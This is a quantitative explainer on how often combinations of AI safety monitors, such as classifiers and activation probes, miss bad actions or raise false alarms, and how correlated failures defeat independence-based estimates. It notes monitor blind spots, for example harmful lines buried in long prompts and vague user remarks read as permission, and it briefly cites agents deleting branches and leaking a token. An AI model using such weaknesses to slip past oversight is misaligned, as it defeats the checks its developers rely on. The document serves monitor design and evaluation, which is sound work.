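# Estimating how often monitors miss rare AI failures, and what changes when the failures are not independent

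## What a threshold-based monitor is and how it can miss a failure

A threshold-based monitor is a program that gives a score to each thing it inspects and raises an alarm when the score passes a fixed value. Spam filters and banks' checks on card payments work this way. Companies that operate large AI models use such monitors on their own systems, because a capable model will sometimes write something or take an action that its developer wants to stop, and no staff could read all the traffic. Single monitors make mistakes, so developers often combine several. They commonly estimate how often the combination fails by treating each monitor's failure as an independent event, like separate throws of a die. When the failures are not independent, the real failure rate can be many times higher than the estimate.

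### What the monitors watch

Some monitors read what a model writes. OpenAI, for instance, screens all traffic on GPT-5's thinking models for biological misuse, according to a summary in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design. A fast classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) first identifies the topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. The screening covers user messages, calls to software tools and the final output.

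Other monitors check actions. An AI agent is a model that acts through software, for example by running commands, editing files or sending web requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier judges each riskier command before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists the kinds of incidents the company wanted to prevent. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

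A monitor can also judge a whole session, for example by counting blocked actions. In auto mode, three blocked actions in a row, or twenty over the session, stop the agent and bring in a person.

### Scores and thresholds

A threshold-based monitor gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a set threshold. One source of scores that takes little compute is a probe, a small model that reads the internal activations of the monitored model while it runs. Google DeepMind's probes, described by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, flag a prompt if its score exceeds the threshold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a score that estimates how safe a text is, so their monitor raises the alarm at the first step where the score drops below the threshold. A score can also be a count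 of flags. If ten monitors each output yes or no, the score is the number of yeses, from 0 to 10, and the threshold is a number in that range.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold-based system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier that needs more compute, and a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) determines whether the exchange is refused. Anthropic tested the system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a system normally records its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The refusal rate was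 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges.

That 0.05% includes any real attacks the system caught, so it is an upper bound on the share of traffic lost to false alarms. It doesn't measure misses, because missed attacks go unflagged, like ordinary traffic.

### Why the threshold trades misses against false alarms

A miss is a bad action that the monitor does not flag, and a false alarm is a harmless action that it does. No threshold avoids both entirely, because the scores of bad and harmless actions overlap. For example, a penetration tester's question about a software flaw can look much like an attacker's. Lowering the threshold catches more bad actions but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse.

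Anthropic made this choice openly when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway. The company widened this margin for Fable 5, accepting more blocked requests from honest users so that it would miss fewer attacks. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on misses, and 2 on false alarms over harmless cybersecurity questions. The heavy weight on ordinary traffic makes sense because nearly all traffic is ordinary, so even a small error rate there would annoy very many people.

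The auto-mode classifier, for which both error rates are published, has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter instructed to lean towards blocking. On its own, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second, slower stage re-examines whatever the first flags, and an action is blocked only if both stages flag it. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Requiring two flags instead of one raises the threshold on the number of flags, and it had the same effect as raising a threshold on a score. The 17% represents about nine misses in only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

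Monitors miss some bad actions more often than others. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt. It missed 13.7% of short cyber-attack prompts and 99.1% of attacks buried in very long ones, where a few harmful lines barely move the average. In most of the auto-mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous operation but treated an earlier user remark as permission for it. A second monitor could easily share either weakness. Another averaging probe would have much the same trouble with long prompts, and another reviewer could interpret the same vague remark the same way. Shared weaknesses like these are the main reason to doubt that different monitors' misses are independent.

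### Three places to count failures

"The monitor misses 10%" is incomplete until we know what the 10% is a share of. Errors can accumulate across monitors, steps and cases.

When several monitors judge one action, whether it gets through depends on how many of them miss it. Auto mode is a small example with two stages, where one miss is enough to let the action through. A panel that required a smaller share of its monitors to flag an action could still block it after several misses.

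When one monitor judges many steps, each step is another opportunity for error. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps and a task takes ten steps. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that 40.1% of harmless tasks will set off at least one alarm if the steps are independent. Without that assumption, the figure can range from 5%, if the same tasks set off an alarm at every step, to 50%, if no task sets off more than one. Repetition can in principle reduce misses, because a session with several bad steps goes undetected only if the monitor misses all of them. Setting the threshold on sessions from the start avoids the need to convert from steps to sessions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) does this by taking the highest score in each session's record and placing the threshold where 90% of harmless sessions stay below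 it.

The last place is deployment, where one monitoring system faces a long stream of cases. Here the unit is the system miss, a bad action that raises no alarm at all. If a system misses one bad action in 1,000 and 5,000 bad actions arrive in a year, five will get through on average, whether or not the misses are independent. Dependence changes how the misses are spread over time. Independent misses would be scattered through the year, but if one attacker finds a phrasing that works and reuses it, there may be none for two years and then a dozen in an afternoon.

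### Independence and correlation

Two failures are independent if knowing that one occurred does not change the chance of the other. Take two monitors, A and B, each of which misses 10% of bad actions. Their joint behaviour can still differ widely:

| What happens to a bad action | Independent failures | Correlation 0.5 | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss it | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Only A misses it | 9% | 4.5% | 0% |
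| Only B misses it | 9% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Both flag it | 81% | 85.5% | 90% |

If monitors A and B each miss 10% of failures independently, they both miss 1% of failures, because 10% of 10% is 1%. They both miss 10% if they fail on exactly the same cases, and the second monitor then adds nothing. Testing A and B separately would give a 10% miss rate for each in both situations, so only testing them on the same cases can distinguish the two.

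Pairwise correlation measures where between these columns a pair of monitors lies. If A misses a share *a* of bad actions and B a share *b*, the correlation is

ρ = (share that both miss − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*) · *b*(1 − *b*)).

The numerator is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds what independence predicts. The denominator rescales it so that 0 means independence and 1 means identical failure. When both monitors have a miss rate of 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 1.9%, nearly double the rate under independence. The correlation can also be negative if each monitor tends to catch what the other misses.

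Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing 1,053 paid testers with the auto-mode classifier. Partway through a coding session, the vendor that ran the study swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both caught 137 and both missed 110. If their misses were independent, we would expect about 100 joint misses. The correlation between their misses is about 0.09.

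That low correlation makes the pair look better than it is. The human testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The correlation is small because the testers missed 86% of all commands, which leaves little room for them to do worse on the ones the classifier missed. With miss rates of 11% and 86%, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.14 even if the testers had approved every command that the classifier missed. A correlation of 1 is possible only when the two miss rates are equal, so the correlation is hard to interpret without knowing both rates.

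The intraclass correlation is the correlation between any two trials in a group of similar trials, such as repeated runs of one monitor on one prompt.

### Ten monitors and a threshold of six

Suppose a panel has ten monitors, each of which misses 10% of bad actions. The panel raises the alarm when at least six monitors flag an action, so a bad action passes when five or more miss it. Requiring six flags limits false alarms, because one or two oversensitive monitors cannot stop a harmless action by themselves.

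A 10% miss rate is a reasonable figure for a single monitor today. All sixteen classifiers that Kramár and colleagues compared missed between 8% and 16% of short cyber-attack prompts, though most did far worse on attacks designed to evade detection.

The average number of monitors that miss a bad action doesn't determine how often bad actions get past this panel. With ten monitors that each miss 10% of bad actions, the average is one miss per bad action, however the failures are related. If the monitors fail strictly in turn, exactly one misses each bad action and the other nine flag it, so nothing gets through. If the panel is instead ten copies of a single monitor, all ten flag 90% of bad actions and all ten miss the rest, so the average is still one miss but 10% of bad actions get through.

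The operator needs to know the chance of five or more misses. This is a tail probability, the chance that a random quantity lands at or beyond a given extreme value. The operator can calculate it from the individual miss rates alone using a tail formula, but only by assuming something about how the failures are related, usually that they are independent.

Averages mislead about single monitors for much the same reason. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions meant to hijack an agent. The probe looked strong, with a 0.92 chance of scoring a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one. Gao then fixed a threshold on separate data, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% of cases, and the probe detected none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The study had planned for at least 40 such cases, so Gao treats the result as falling short of evidence.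 The 0.92 is an average over every pairing of a safe attempt with an unsafe one, so it gives very little information about the few harmless cases with the highest scores. But the alarm depends on those few, because the threshold has to be above nearly all harmless cases.

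## Calculating miss and false-alarm rates when failures are independent

If the ten monitors fail independently, the operator can calculate how often a bad action gets past the panel from the 10% miss rate alone.

### The exact answer for ten monitors

Suppose monitors 1 to 5 miss a bad action and monitors 6 to 10 flag it. Because the failures are independent, the chance of this is the product of the ten separate chances, 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about six in a million. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten monitors miss, and each is equally likely. The chance that exactly five miss is therefore 252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵ = 0.00149.

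In general, if each of *n* monitors misses with chance *p*, the chance that exactly *i* of them miss is

P(*i* misses) = C(*n*, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* monitors from *n*. This is the binomial model. For the panel of ten it gives these chances:

| Monitors that miss the action | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.387 |
| 2 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.0574 |
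| 4 | 0.0112 |
| 5 | 0.00149 |
| 6 | 0.000138 |
| 7 or more | 0.0000091 |

The action passes in the last three rows. Their probabilities add up to 0.00163, so about one bad action in 612 passes. A sum like this, from some count upwards, is called a binomial tail.

Based on the table, exactly five monitors should miss in 91% of system misses, leaving the panel one flag short of raising the alarm. All ten should miss together only once in ten billion bad actions.

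The panel's miss rate is very sensitive to uncertainty in the 10% miss rate measured for each monitor. If each monitor actually missed 15% of bad actions, the panel would miss 0.99% of them, six times as many as at 10%.

The operator can calculate the exact chance of *i* misses even when the monitors have different miss rates, by adding the monitors one at a time. After each addition, the chance of *i* misses is the old chance of *i* misses times the chance that the new monitor flags the action, plus the old chance of *i* − 1 misses times the chance that the new monitor misses it. Take five monitors that miss 2% of bad actions and five that miss 18%. The average is still 10%, but the chance of five or more misses falls to 0.00077, because the five better monitors rarely miss.

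### Deriving the Chernoff bound

The Chernoff bound is a formula that helps show how a binomial tail changes as the panel grows. A computer can add up the exact tail instantly, but the sum doesn't show this pattern. The bound also works for monitors that output scores between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or a no, where the binomial sum doesn't apply. It is named after Chernoff, whose *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis* (1952) showed that tail probabilities for a sum of *n* independent observations behave roughly like the *n*th power of a fixed number.

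The usual proof starts from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and its average is *A*, the chance that it reaches *v* or more is at most *A*/*v*, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above *A*. The average number of misses in the panel is one, so the chance of five or more is at most 1/5. This bound is more than a hundred times the actual chance. The proof gets a tighter bound by applying the inequality to a quantity that grows much faster than the number of misses.

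Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, sets out the argument in general form. For the panel of ten, with *m* for the number of misses, it has four steps:

1. **Take an exponential.** Choose any number *z* greater than 1 and consider *z*ᵐ. It equals 1 when no monitor misses, and each further miss multiplies it by *z*. The panel suffers five or more misses exactly when *z*ᵐ is at least *z*⁵.
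2. **Apply Markov's inequality.** The chance of five or more misses is at most E[*z*ᵐ] / *z*⁵, where E[*z*ᵐ] is the average of *z*ᵐ. Textbooks usually write *z* as *e* to some power, and so this average is known as an exponential moment.
3. **Calculate the average.** *z*ᵐ is a product of ten factors, one per monitor. A monitor's factor is *z* if it misses and 1 if it flags the action, which averages 0.1*z* + 0.9. For independent monitors the average of the product is the product of the averages, (0.1*z* + 0.9)¹⁰.
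4. **Choose the best *z*.** The chance is now at most [(0.1*z* + 0.9) / √*z*]¹⁰ for every *z* above 1. With *z* = 2 this comes to 0.081, with *z* = 4 to 0.013, and with *z* = 20 to 0.013 again. Calculus puts the minimum at *z* = 9, where the expression in square brackets is 1.8/3 = 0.6.

The Chernoff bound for the panel is therefore 0.6¹⁰ = 0.0060.

The same steps work for any panel. Let *a* be the share of monitors that must miss for a bad action to pass, with *a* greater than *p*. The best *z* is *a*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *a*)), and after substitution the bound becomes

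P(at least *an* misses) ≤ exp(−*n* · D(*a*‖*p*)),

where D(*a*‖*p*) = *a* ln(*a*/*p*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*)).

D is the relative entropy, which measures how far the miss rate *a* is from the miss rate *p*. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. In the example, *a* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.1, so D is 0.511, and exp(−5.11) is again 0.0060.

That is 3.7 times the exact answer. A different proof in Mulzer's survey, due to Chvátal, shows where the excess comes from. It multiplies each binomial chance in the table by a weight, and the weighted chances add up to the Chernoff bound. With *z* = 9, the weight is 1 for five misses and grows by a factor of 9 with each additional miss, so it is 1/81 for three misses, 1/9 for four, 9 for six and 81 for seven. Of the total of 0.0060, the exact chance of five or more misses accounts for 0.0016. The extra weight on six or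 more misses adds 0.0021, and cases with fewer than five misses, in which the panel does raise the alarm, add another 0.0023.

The formula is most useful for planning. Suppose a larger panel follows the same rule, so that a bad action passes when half or more of the monitors miss it. Each added monitor multiplies the bound by 0.6. With twenty monitors, the bound is 0.000037, about five times the exact figure of 0.0000072. An operator using the bound would need 28 monitors to get below one system miss per million bad actions. The exact sum gives 24, so using the bound adds only four monitors to the panel.

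### Hoeffding's bound, and which method to use

Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, derived a bound that needs even less information. It applies to any sum of independent quantities with known ranges. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it in this form:

P(sum exceeds its average by *t* or more) ≤ exp(−2*t*² / R),

where R is the sum of the squared ranges. Each monitor contributes 0 or 1 to the number of misses, so its range is 1, and R is 10 for ten monitors. Five misses exceed the average of one by four. The bound is exp(−2 × 16 / 10) = exp(−3.2) = 0.041, about 25 times the exact answer.

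Hoeffding's bound is this loose because it depends on the miss rate only through the average number of misses. If ten monitors each miss half of all bad actions, they average five misses, so nine or more misses is again at least four above the average, and the bound is again 0.041. The exact chance is 0.011, almost seven times the exact chance for the panel whose monitors each miss 10%. When each monitor misses rarely, the number of misses varies less, so an excess of four is less likely. The Chernoff bound accounts for this, but Hoeffding's bound does not.

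| Method | Chance of five or more misses | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial tail | 0.00163 | Each monitor's miss rate |
| Chernoff bound | 0.0060 | The average miss rate |
| Hoeffding's bound | 0.041 | The excess over the average, and the ranges |

For yes-or-no monitors with known miss rates, there is little reason to report anything but the exact tail, which takes one line in a spreadsheet. The Chernoff bound is useful for deciding how large a panel should be, or when only the average miss rate is available. Mulzer proves that the bound still holds when miss rates differ between monitors, and when monitors give scores between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. For the panel with five monitors at 2% and five at 18%, the bound stays at 0.0060.

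Hoeffding's bound is useful when a monitor's miss rate is unknown. Because the bound holds for every possible miss rate, someone who has tested the monitor on *n* cases can use it to calculate how far the measured rate could be from the true one. When the miss rate is already known, the bound gives a poor estimate of how likely a rare failure is.

### Many steps and many actions

One monitor that checks many steps can replace many monitors that check one action. Suppose a monitor has a 0.3 chance of missing each bad step, an attack takes ten bad steps, and a single flag stops it. The attack succeeds only if the monitor misses all ten steps. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.3¹⁰ = 0.0000059, or about one attack in 169,000.

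Almost all of this protection comes from the number of steps. An attack that needs only two bad steps gets through 9% of the time, and one that needs a single step gets through 30% of the time. Protection also depends on how many flags it takes to stop the session. If the operator waits for three flags, to avoid interrupting people over one or two false alarms, the ten-step attack succeeds whenever the monitor flags two steps or fewer. This has a probability of 0.0016, about 270 times as high as when one flag is enough.

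If a deployment includes a million bad actions and the system's miss rate is 0.00163, the system will miss about 1,635 of them on average. A single monitor with a 10% miss rate would miss 100,000. An operator would allow for about 6,000 system misses when planning with the Chernoff bound, and about 41,000 with Hoeffding's bound.

If the million outcomes are also independent of one another, the total will usually be close to its average, falling between roughly 1,555 and 1,715 in 95% of such deployments. An operator who found 3,000 could rule out bad luck and would have to conclude that the miss rate or the assumption of independence was wrong.

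### How often harmless behaviour raises the alarm

The binomial tail gives false-alarm rates too, with wrong flags taking the place of misses. Suppose each of the ten monitors also flags 5% of harmless actions by mistake. A false alarm then requires six or more wrong flags on one action. The table shows what different thresholds would do, still on the assumption that the monitors err independently:

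| Flags needed for an alarm | System misses per million bad actions | False alarms per million harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 401,263 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 86,138 |
| 4 | 9 | 1,028 |
| 5 | 147 | 64 |
| 6 | 1,635 | 3 |
| 8 | 70,191 | 0.002 |

The 40.1% in the top row matches Gao's figure for one monitor on ten harmless steps because the arithmetic is the same. If monitors err independently, requiring five flags instead of one cuts false alarms by a factor of about 6,000 and still leaves only 147 misses per million. Shared errors can make both misses and false alarms much more common.

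The better choice between a threshold of five flags and one of six depends on how common bad actions are. If one action in a million is bad, a threshold of five produces about 64 false alarms for every real one, while a threshold of six produces about three.

### The Poisson approximation

Some thresholds apply to a count over hundreds or thousands of events, each with a small chance of a wrong flag. The binomial model is then very close to a simpler one, the Poisson distribution, in which the average count λ determines everything:

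P(*j* flags) ≈ *e*^(−λ) · λʲ / *j*!

For *k* events that each have a chance *p* of a wrong flag, λ is *k* × *p*. If the chances differ between events but are all small, λ is their sum.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) measures the error by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to any one event. Le Cam's inequality limits this distance to twice the sum of the squared probabilities of the individual events. For 1,000 events at 0.5% each, the limit is 0.050 and the actual distance is 0.0012. For 50 events at 10% each, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1, but the actual distance is only 0.026.

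The approximation can still be inaccurate in the tail when the distance is small. An error of 0.0012 hardly matters if an event has a probability of 0.5, but it is six times the size of a probability of 0.0002. For the panel of ten monitors, where *p* is 0.1 and λ is 1, the Poisson formula gives a probability of 0.0037 for five or more misses, more than twice the exact figure. The approximation is suited to large numbers of very unlikely events. For a small panel, the exact sum is just as easy to calculate.

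### Screening a million innocent people

Pollanen applies the approximation to a surveillance system that checks each person against 1,000 attributes, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one attribute, and the system raises an alert at 15 matches.

An innocent person matches five attributes on average, and the threshold of 15 is three times that. The Poisson formula puts the chance of 15 or more matches at 0.000226, which produces about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. If each person's matches are independent of everyone else's, the chance of no false alerts is around 10⁻⁹⁸.

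The exact binomial tail is 0.000216, so the approximation is about 5% too high here and overstates the expected number of alerts by ten. The Chernoff bound for a Poisson count gives 0.0015, nearly seven times too high. Hoeffding's bound gives exp(−0.2), or 0.82, which is too loose to be useful because it depends on the ranges of the variables. Those ranges allow 1,000 matches, and an excess of ten is small by comparison.

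An innocent person is far more likely to match any 15 of the 1,000 attributes than 15 attributes named in advance. The chance of matching 15 named attributes is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵, so a false alert would be virtually impossible even if everyone on Earth were screened. But the system accepts any 15, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose them. Multiplying that number by the chance of matching a given set and the chance of matching nothing else gives about 0.00015, the probability of exactly 15 matches. People with more than 15 matches account for the rest of the 0.000226.

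A reviewer can easily make the same mistake after an alarm on an AI agent. Seeing 15 suspicious flags in one session, the reviewer may calculate the chance of those particular flags occurring in a harmless session, which is extremely small. The relevant number is the chance that a harmless session of that length collects 15 flags of any kind.

Raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 reduces the expected false alerts in the city from 226 to about 0.35, though it also lets more real targets go unflagged. Pollanen's claim that no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure beyond a critical scale is therefore too strong for this example. His argument is much stronger for a system that keeps collecting data under a fixed threshold. If the number of attributes doubles to 2,000 and the threshold stays at 15, the average number of matches rises to ten and the expected false alerts rise to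 about 83,000.

Claude Code's auto mode uses thresholds of this kind and stops a session after twenty blocked actions in total or three in a row. At the classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 1,000 harmless actions would have four wrong blocks on average. If the blocks are independent, the chance of reaching twenty is about one in 100 million, and the chance of three in a row somewhere in the session is about six in 100,000. Nearly all false stops would therefore come from the three-in-a-row rule. An agent that responds to a block by trying something similar would trigger that rule more often than this.

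Small differences in how often harmless behaviour matches an attribute also produce large differences in false alarms. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 people each, under a system that flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 attributes. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute in the first neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the second, which the police watch more closely. The first has about 1,400 false alarms and the second about 32,300, so a fourfold difference in the match rate produces a 23-fold difference in false alarms. A monitor that looks for cyber-attacks could similarly raise many more false alarms about security researchers, because their ordinary work contains more of what it flags.

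### The step that requires independence

All of these calculations multiply chances at some point, and the multiplication is valid only for independent events. In the Chernoff derivation it happens once, in step 3, where the average of a product of ten factors becomes the product of ten averages:

E[*z*ᵐ] = (0.1*z* + 0.9)¹⁰.

Steps 1 and 2 hold for any ten monitors, however their failures are related, and step 4 only looks for the lowest value produced by step 3.

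The bound does not require full independence. Mulzer proves that it holds whenever, for every group of monitors, the chance that all of them miss is no greater than the product of their miss rates. Monitors that never miss the same action meet this condition. The bound can fail only when some group of monitors misses together more often than the product of their miss rates.

Ten copies of a single monitor are the extreme case. Since they all miss or none does, *z*ᵐ is either *z*¹⁰ or 1, and its average is 0.9 + 0.1*z*¹⁰. At *z* = 9 that is about 349 million, compared with 357 for independent monitors. Dividing by 9⁵, as in step 2, gives a bound of 5,905, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The lowest bound is 0.6, at a *z* of about 1.25. This bound is valid, since the true chance is 0.1, but it is much weaker than the bound for independent monitors, which is 0.6¹⁰, or about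 0.0060.

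## Measuring a monitor's miss rate from test cases

The ten-monitor calculation assumed that each monitor misses exactly 10% of bad actions. An operator has to estimate a monitor's actual miss rate by running it on known bad actions and counting the misses. Another test of the same size would give a slightly different count, so the operator also needs an upper limit, the highest miss rate reasonably consistent with the result.

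### From a count of misses to an upper limit

Suppose a monitor misses 15 of 150 independent test cases. The measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be higher. A monitor that really misses 12% of bad actions would miss 15 or fewer in about 27% of such tests. At a true rate of 15%, this would happen in 5% of tests, and at 20%, in fewer than one test in 1,000.

The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the miss rate at which a result this good has a chance of just 5%, so here it is 15%. For *x* misses in *n* cases, it is the value *u* that solves

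P(*x* or fewer misses in *n* cases, if the miss rate is *u*) = 0.05.

The left side is a binomial tail. This calculation uses the observed count to find an upper limit on the miss rate, whereas the previous ones started from a miss rate and found the chance of a count. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, *x* + 1, *n* − *x*) gives the limit. When cases are independent, this rule gives a limit at or above the true miss rate at least 95% of the time.

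The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, adds a multiple of the standard error to the measured rate. It works badly for rare events. If a monitor misses nothing in the test, the standard error is zero, so the upper limit is also zero, even if the test had only five cases. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, adopt Clopper-Pearson for US health statistics. They note that it performs well when events are few and is generally conservative. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is somewhat higher than the limits used here.

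Small tests leave a lot of room. For auto mode's nine or so misses in 52 cases, the 95% upper limit is 28%.

The upper limit on the miss rate accounts only for chance in which test cases were sampled. Applying it to deployment assumes that the monitor will face the same kinds of bad actions there, in the same proportions, as in the test. A monitor tested mostly on short attacks can have a low upper limit and still miss nearly all long ones.

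### When the test finds no misses

With no misses the equation is easy to solve. A monitor with miss rate *u* flags all *n* independent cases with chance (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small drug trials, where researchers often see no cases of a side effect and have to decide what they can conclude from that. In one example, the cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate under the treatment is below 31%. That is enough to justify a larger trial, but the true rate could still be well over 20%.

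For 95% confidence, the limit is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small:

| Independent cases, no misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A single miss among 300 cases raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%. To get back to 1.0%, the operator would need a total of 473 cases with no further misses.

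The operator should also expect a monitor that is only just good enough to fail the test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss, while one with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. So a test that can demonstrate a given limit is only practical for monitors whose true miss rate is several times lower than that limit.

### How errors in the miss rate grow in the tail

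The panel's miss rate rises sixfold, from 0.0016 to 0.0099, when each monitor misses 15% instead of 10%, because a system miss requires five monitors to miss. The chance that five given monitors all miss becomes 1.5⁵, or 7.6, times as high. The overall increase is slightly smaller because the other five are a little less likely to flag the action. If each monitor missed 20%, double the assumed rate, the panel's miss rate would be 0.033, about twenty times as high as at 10%.

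The next table shows what this does to an operator who measures a 10% miss rate for every monitor and then, to be careful, calculates the panel's miss rate from the upper limits:

| Misses in the test of each monitor | 95% upper limit | Panel's miss rate at that limit | Compared with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 150 | 15.0% | 0.0099 | 6 times |
| 30 of 300 | 13.3% | 0.0059 | 3.6 times |
| 100 of 1,000 | 11.7% | 0.0033 | 2 times |

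Using all ten upper limits at once is pessimistic if the ten estimates are wrong only by chance, because some will be too low and others too high. But if the operator tests all ten monitors on the same cases, and those cases are easier than real attacks, all ten estimates will be too low. These errors don't offset each other, and a larger test of the same kind won't correct them.

The operator could instead test the whole panel and count system misses. The estimate would then not require raising a miss rate to the fifth power or assuming that the monitors are independent, but the test would have to be larger. To support an upper limit of 0.0016, the panel would have to handle about 1,800 independent bad actions without a system miss. A panel whose true miss rate was 0.0016 would do that only about one time in twenty.

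### Tests that repeat the same scenarios

Bad actions to test on are scarce, so developers often write a few scenarios and generate variants of each. A test of 300 cases might contain 30 scenarios with ten variants each. In one scenario, an agent might leak a password, with variants that change the file names and the wording. If the monitor catches one variant, it will probably catch the other nine, so those nine add less information than nine new scenarios would.

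The intraclass correlation ρ, here the correlation between any two variants of one scenario, makes it possible to calculate how much less. Let *p* be the miss rate, *m* the number of variants per scenario, and *n* the total number of cases. Each case counts 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A scenario has *m* variants and *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρ*v*. The variance of its number of misses is therefore

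*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* = *mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If different scenarios are independent, their variances simply add up. Dividing the total number of misses by *n* gives the measured miss rate, whose variance is

(*v*/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

For *n* independent cases it would be *v*/*n*. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and *n* divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. For the 300 cases, the results are as follows:

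| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective cases | 95% upper limit with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the test is worth about 55 independent cases, and the limit rises from 1% to more than 5%. Writing more variants would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 60, the number of scenarios divided by ρ. A hundred variants of each scenario would make 3,000 cases, equivalent to 59 independent ones.

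Survey statisticians have the same problem, because people from one neighbourhood tend to resemble each other. Parker and colleagues give an example from a national health survey that draws its participants from 15 counties a year. Its sample of 447 non-Hispanic Black children had an effective size of only 145 for estimating how common high blood pressure was.

When the test does produce misses, the usual correction replaces *n* in the Clopper-Pearson formula with the effective sample size. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, attributes this method to Korn and Graubard (1998), and the program also adjusts for the number of independent groups. Thirty misses in 300 independent cases gave an upper limit of 13.3%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the limit rises to about 19%, even without the adjustment for the number of groups. Ten independent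 monitors with that miss rate would let 2.9% of bad actions through, which is 18 times the figure calculated from the measured 10%.

### Why the correction is approximate when there are no misses

If a monitor misses nothing in a test, ρ can't be estimated from that test, because all the outcomes are the same. Parker and colleagues treat the effective sample size as undefined in this case, use the full sample size instead, and have a statistician review the result before publication. For a monitor, the full sample size would give the optimistic 1%. It is safer to take ρ from another test in which the monitor did miss some cases, or from the same monitor at a stricter threshold, and to show how the limit changes over a range of plausible values of ρ.

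Two patterns of failure with the same ρ can have different zero-miss limits, because the limit depends on the chance of seeing no misses, while the design effect describes the variance of the measured rate. Suppose that in half of the scenarios the monitor treats all ten variants alike, and in the other half it treats each variant independently. The correlation is 0.5, and the upper limit for the 300 cases, calculated directly, is 1.9%. Suppose instead that the monitor has a weakness that shows up in about one scenario in ten, where it misses about half the variants, and that it never misses elsewhere. The correlation is again 0.5, but the upper limit is 5.0%. The 5.3% from the effective sample size is close to the second limit but much too cautious for the first. An operator who doesn't know the pattern has good reason to use the higher figure.

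### Why testing cannot demonstrate very high reliability

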